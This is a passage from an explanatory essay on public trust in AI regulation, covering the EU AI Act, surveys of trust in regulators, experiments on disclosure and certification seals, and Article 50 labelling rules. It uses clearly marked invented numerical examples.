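Pollsters could test the prediction because the AI Act's duties for hiring and credit systems start across the EU on a single date in December 2027. They could ask the same question in the EU and the UK shortly before that date and again two years later. If the share of people comfortable with AI decisions rose by six percentage points in the EU and by four in the UK, pollsters could attribute about two points of the EU's rise to the law.

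A two-point effect would be hard to detect. With 3,500 people in each place at each date, the difference between the two changes has a margin of error of more than three points. The effect would have to be about four and a half points for the pollsters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The UK might also pass its own law in the meantime, which would spoil the comparison.

People would also have to notice the law. In the 2024 survey, 93% of UK residents had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims. Rules on these systems could work well even if most of the public did not know that the systems or the rules existed.

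### Trust in the people who regulate

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people in many countries how much they trust particular governments to regulate AI effectively. According to IT-Online, Pew's 2025 report drew on a sample of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, surveyed between 8 January and 26 April, plus two separate US surveys. The 2025 figures come from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from its *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), which covers 13,696 adults.

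| Regulator | Median share who trust it, 25 countries, 2025 | Median share who trust it, 12 other countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The two rounds in this table covered different countries, so the table is not evidence that trust in the EU collapsed. The 2026 group is mostly middle-income countries, where people tend to view China more favourably. People usually trust their own country most. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to do so, with the highest share in India and the lowest in Greece.

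The EU's 53% in 2025 is weak evidence that passing the most detailed AI law earned it trust. The law is the same in every member state, yet trust in the EU to regulate AI ranged from around seven in ten in Germany and the Netherlands to around four in ten in Greece and Italy. Trust was also only slightly higher in the nine member states surveyed (a median of 54%) than outside the EU (48%).

General feelings about the EU explain much more of people's trust in it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In the US, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to regulate AI. Few of these respondents could have been judging how well AI rules are enforced, since the AI Act's main duties had not yet started.

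In 2026, people who had heard a lot about AI were often more likely than people who had heard less to trust foreign regulators. In Sri Lanka, 76% of the first group trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 44% of the second. These differences may not show that information builds trust, because in most places with this pattern, people who had heard less were also more likely to answer "not sure". That answer counts as not trusting in these figures, even if the person has no doubts about the regulator.

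*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that researchers at RAND, a US research institute, conducted in March and April 2025. It asked about types of overseer rather than particular governments. When rating the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems on a scale up to ten, 78% of respondents chose six or more and 48% chose ten. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer.

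Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, although it could also mean distrust of everyone on the list. Their regression gives their reading some support, because people who cared more about monitoring were more willing to name certain overseers. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a partnership of several countries over "none of the above" by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. However, people who cared more about monitoring were less willing to name a private firm.

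Among those who did choose an organisation, more than half preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership. However, the question was about who should run powerful AI systems, not who should regulate them, so respondents could not say, for example, that they wanted a private laboratory to operate a model and a government to inspect the laboratory. In Navigator Research's poll, which did cover regulation, Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry.

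### Telling people about AI in government

Experiments can show what changes the opinions that surveys record. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 UK adults read short descriptions of three government tasks: collecting tax, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. For each task, participants read one of five versions, assigned at random. One version described officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it and the benefits of using AI. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different risk: that the government would become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions, or that its workings would be too opaque to assess.

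After each description, participants rated how much they trusted their government and how much they felt they were losing control over its decisions. Reading about the benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71. When the description included a risk alongside the same benefits, trust fell below the level for officials working without AI.

People felt a greater loss of control in every version with AI than in the version with officials. On a seven-point scale, the sense of losing control was 4.14 for officials, about 4.5 for AI when only its benefits were described, and about 5.4 for each version that described a risk. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

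Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about regulation. Half of the trust measure asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make it more efficient, so some of the gain may come from people repeating what they had read. More importantly, no version mentioned a safeguard. Another version could have described the risk and then an independent inspector with the power to switch the system off. If trust had returned to 3.21 or higher, that would have been direct evidence that people find regulation reassuring.

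King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that compared information with experience. They randomly gave more than 1,500 workers either a human manager or an "AI boss" that assigned their tasks. Having an AI boss affected the workers' performance and job satisfaction, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education, whether their experience had been good or bad.

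In one study, expert commentary changed people's support for using AI in public policy, and the effect was still visible days later. Sceptics who read about benefits such as accuracy and consistency became more supportive, while people who read about risks such as racial bias became less so. The study measured support, which is not quite the same as trust, since people can support a system they trust only a little if the alternative is worse.

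These results cast doubt on the idea that the AI Act will improve products and that people will then come to trust AI through good experiences with it. If a good experience with one AI system doesn't change anyone's view of others, public trust will depend more on what people read. However, working briefly for an algorithm is very different from having one decide a welfare claim, and a decision with real consequences might leave a stronger impression.

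In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), public administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested disclosure about specific decisions rather than about AI in general. In one scenario, an algorithm was involved in refusing a visa, and in the other, it flagged suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection did, and part of the increase was in trust in the official who made the decision. The effects differed between the two scenarios, so he could not conclude that explanations would work everywhere.

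These findings somewhat support rights to an explanation, but offer less support for public registers of algorithms. Participants could not check the explanations, so a false one might have reassured them just as well. The Austrian credit firm also gave an explanation when it told a refused customer that it gave her data "equal weighting".

### People who admit to using AI

Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person using the tool. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. Students, for example, placed about 16% less trust in a professor who admitted using AI to grade their work. Softer wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the result, did not eliminate the loss of trust. Trust fell even further when somebody else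 exposed the AI use.

So whether honesty pays depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose admitting to AI use costs a professor d points of trust, being exposed costs D, and the chance of exposure is p. Silence costs pD on average, so admitting it is better only if:

p > d ÷ D

If d is 16 and D is 24 (an invented figure), the professor should admit it only when the chance of exposure is more than two in three, which is higher than most professors face. A legal duty to disclose, with a penalty as bad for the professor as losing another 56 points, would lower the threshold to 16 ÷ 80, or one in five. A duty with no enforcement would leave the threshold at two in three, and the losses from disclosing would fall on the most honest professors.

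### Seals of approval

A company could show the public a seal from someone who has checked the details of its AI system, instead of publishing those details. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more. In the survey, labels significantly raised trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, particularly where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance.

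Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) got a less favorable result for seals in *In Seal We Trust?*. Seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the issuing institution. The two studies used different materials and samples, so the disagreement may not be deep. The finding about institutional trust also helps explain the survey results, since a seal from an institution people already distrust gives them little reason to change their minds.

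Neither study could show whether a seal leads people to trust the right systems. Testing that would require putting seals on both good and bad products and checking whether people trusted the good ones more. The AI Act has its own seal, the CE marking, which providers must put on high-risk systems. A hiring-software vendor applies it after assessing its own product, so a job applicant would be wrong to think that an outside inspector had approved it.

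The experiments differ in what people learned and in whom or what they were asked to trust.

| Researchers | What people learned or experienced | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuttke and colleagues | Benefits of AI in public services | Trust in the state | Gain |
| Wuttke and colleagues | The same benefits and one risk | Trust in the state | Loss |
| Margalit and Raviv | Working for an AI boss | Support for AI in public policy | No change |
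| Margalit and Raviv | Expert commentary on AI | Support for AI in public policy | Gain or loss, depending on the content |
| Grimmelikhuijsen | Reasons for a decision | Trust in the algorithm and partly in the official | Gain, but not equally in both scenarios |
| Schilke and Reimann | That someone had used AI | Trust in the user | Loss |
| Scharowski and colleagues | That a system had a certification label | Trust in the tool | Gain |
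| Wischnewski and colleagues | That a system had a seal | Trust in the tool | No change overall, gain among those who trusted the issuer |

People's trust rose when they received a reassuring message and fell when they received a worrying one, so the effect of disclosure on trust depends on its content. A law that makes companies publish their products' faults will probably lower trust in some of those products.

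### The labels that Article 50 requires

Most of the Act's documents go to companies and officials. Article 50 is the exception, and most of its duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide them into four:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI.
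- Providers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories by their biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The transparency rules have exceptions. For instance, a chatbot needs no notice if it is obviously a machine, and a newspaper need not label an AI-written article if an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Researchers have not had time to measure how that duty affects trust.

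Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission published the guidelines in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. According to the guidelines, which are not binding, the duties are meant to reduce deception, fraud and manipulation, and to limit the damage that AI-generated content does to "societal trust". This goal differs from the one on the Commission's policy page. "Societal trust" here means people's trust in what they see, hear and read, and a label could protect it by making them more suspicious of some content.

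When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about mental health chatbots, 63% of people worried that it might be unclear they were not talking to a human. A notice that identifies the chatbot as an AI resolves this concern, but users still have to judge the advice themselves.

Labels on content are more open to objection. Jones Walker, a US law firm, points out that people can learn from a label how something was made, but not whether it is true, who is responsible for it or what to do if it is wrong. People who make fakes to commit fraud are also the least likely to label them.

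In an invented example, a news feed carries 1,000 images, of which 100 are realistic AI-generated scenes. Sixty of these are honest reconstructions and 40 are meant to deceive. Another 45 images are genuine photographs that mislead, perhaps because their captions describe a different event. The people posting the images label all 60 honest reconstructions and ten of the deceptive scenes.

| | Misleading | Not misleading |
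|---|---|---|
| With a label | 10 | 60 |
| Without a label | 75 | 855 |

A reader who distrusts only the labelled images will wrongly doubt 60 of them and miss 75 of the 85 misleading images. The label still carries some information, since 14% of labelled images mislead, compared with 8% of the rest. But if no deceivers used labels, every labelled image would be honest, and readers who treated the label as a warning would doubt only honest images.

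Experiments suggest that many readers treat an AI label as a warning. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people in the US and UK rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The drop was about a third as large as the one from a "false" label.

Labels on some content may also make unlabelled content seem more truthful. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* calls this an "implied authenticity effect". It gives the example of genuine but unrelated riot footage that people circulated during recent school protests in France to support false claims linking ethnic groups to violence. The footage would not have needed an AI label, and it may have looked more convincing beside images that had one.

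The objection is weaker for deepfakes than for text. If AI made a recording of a minister taking a bribe, the recording is no evidence that he took one, so how it was made bears directly on whether to believe it. But a reader can check a paragraph about inflation against the statistics, whoever wrote it. Article 50 partly reflects this distinction. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, deployers have no general duty to label everything they make with AI, and the rule on text covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest.

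The duty to mark output also partly addresses the problem of deceivers, because it falls on the company that makes the AI tool and applies whatever the user intends. A platform could detect the mark and add a visible label itself. European Law Blog sees a risk here, since a platform that labels all marked content would put the same label on a truthful illustration and a malicious fake. Its main complaint is that Article 50 requires labels to be "clear and distinguishable" but doesn't require anyone to check whether they help viewers tell misleading content from honest content.

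### When trust ought to fall

If trust drops after a disclosure, the disclosure may have done harm, or people may have trusted too much before. The average drop doesn't show which happened. In the invented example below, people rate their trust in two hiring programs out of 100, first without information and then after reading one of two notices.

| | No information | After a specific notice | After a vague notice |
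|---|---|---|---|
| Good program | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Poor program | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Both notices cut average trust by ten points. The specific notice, which might give the error rate for each group of applicants, helped people tell the programs apart. The vague notice, which might say only that the employer uses AI, made people equally wary of both programs. A pollster looking only at the averages would call both notices failures. A company seeking customers would have reason to oppose the specific notice only if its own program were poor.

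Most of the experiments on trust could not show whether a change in trust was warranted, because the researchers varied what people learned but did not measure whether the system deserved their trust. In the study by Wuttke and colleagues, for example, people who trust a government less after learning that it uses a system whose decisions they can't contest are responding sensibly if the government really does adopt such a system. But a warning that leaves out a working appeals process would be misleading.

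Schilke and Reimann's professor who discloses using AI to grade is a harder case. Suppose 60 of 100 professors use AI to grade, and 20 of them admit it. Of the 80 who say nothing, 40 also use it. Students who trust the 20 less and the 80 completely are making a mistake, mostly about the 80. They may be right to care who grades their work, but they should also be fairly wary of professors who haven't said whether they use AI.

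If every professor obeyed a duty to disclose AI use, silence would mean that a professor had not used AI, and the 20 honest professors would no longer look worse than colleagues who used it secretly. This is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than the claim that it will raise trust, but it depends entirely on enforcement. If only half of the 60 users obeyed, the 70 professors who stayed silent would still include 30 secret users.

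The Act's notice to the woman at number 130 is closer to the vague kind. It tells her that her prospective employer used a high-risk system, which she may not have known was possible, and she will probably trust the employer less. She would react the same way to a company whose program treats career gaps fairly, because the notice doesn't let her tell the two apart. If it also gave the share of suitable applicants with long career gaps that the program misses, her trust could depend on that figure.
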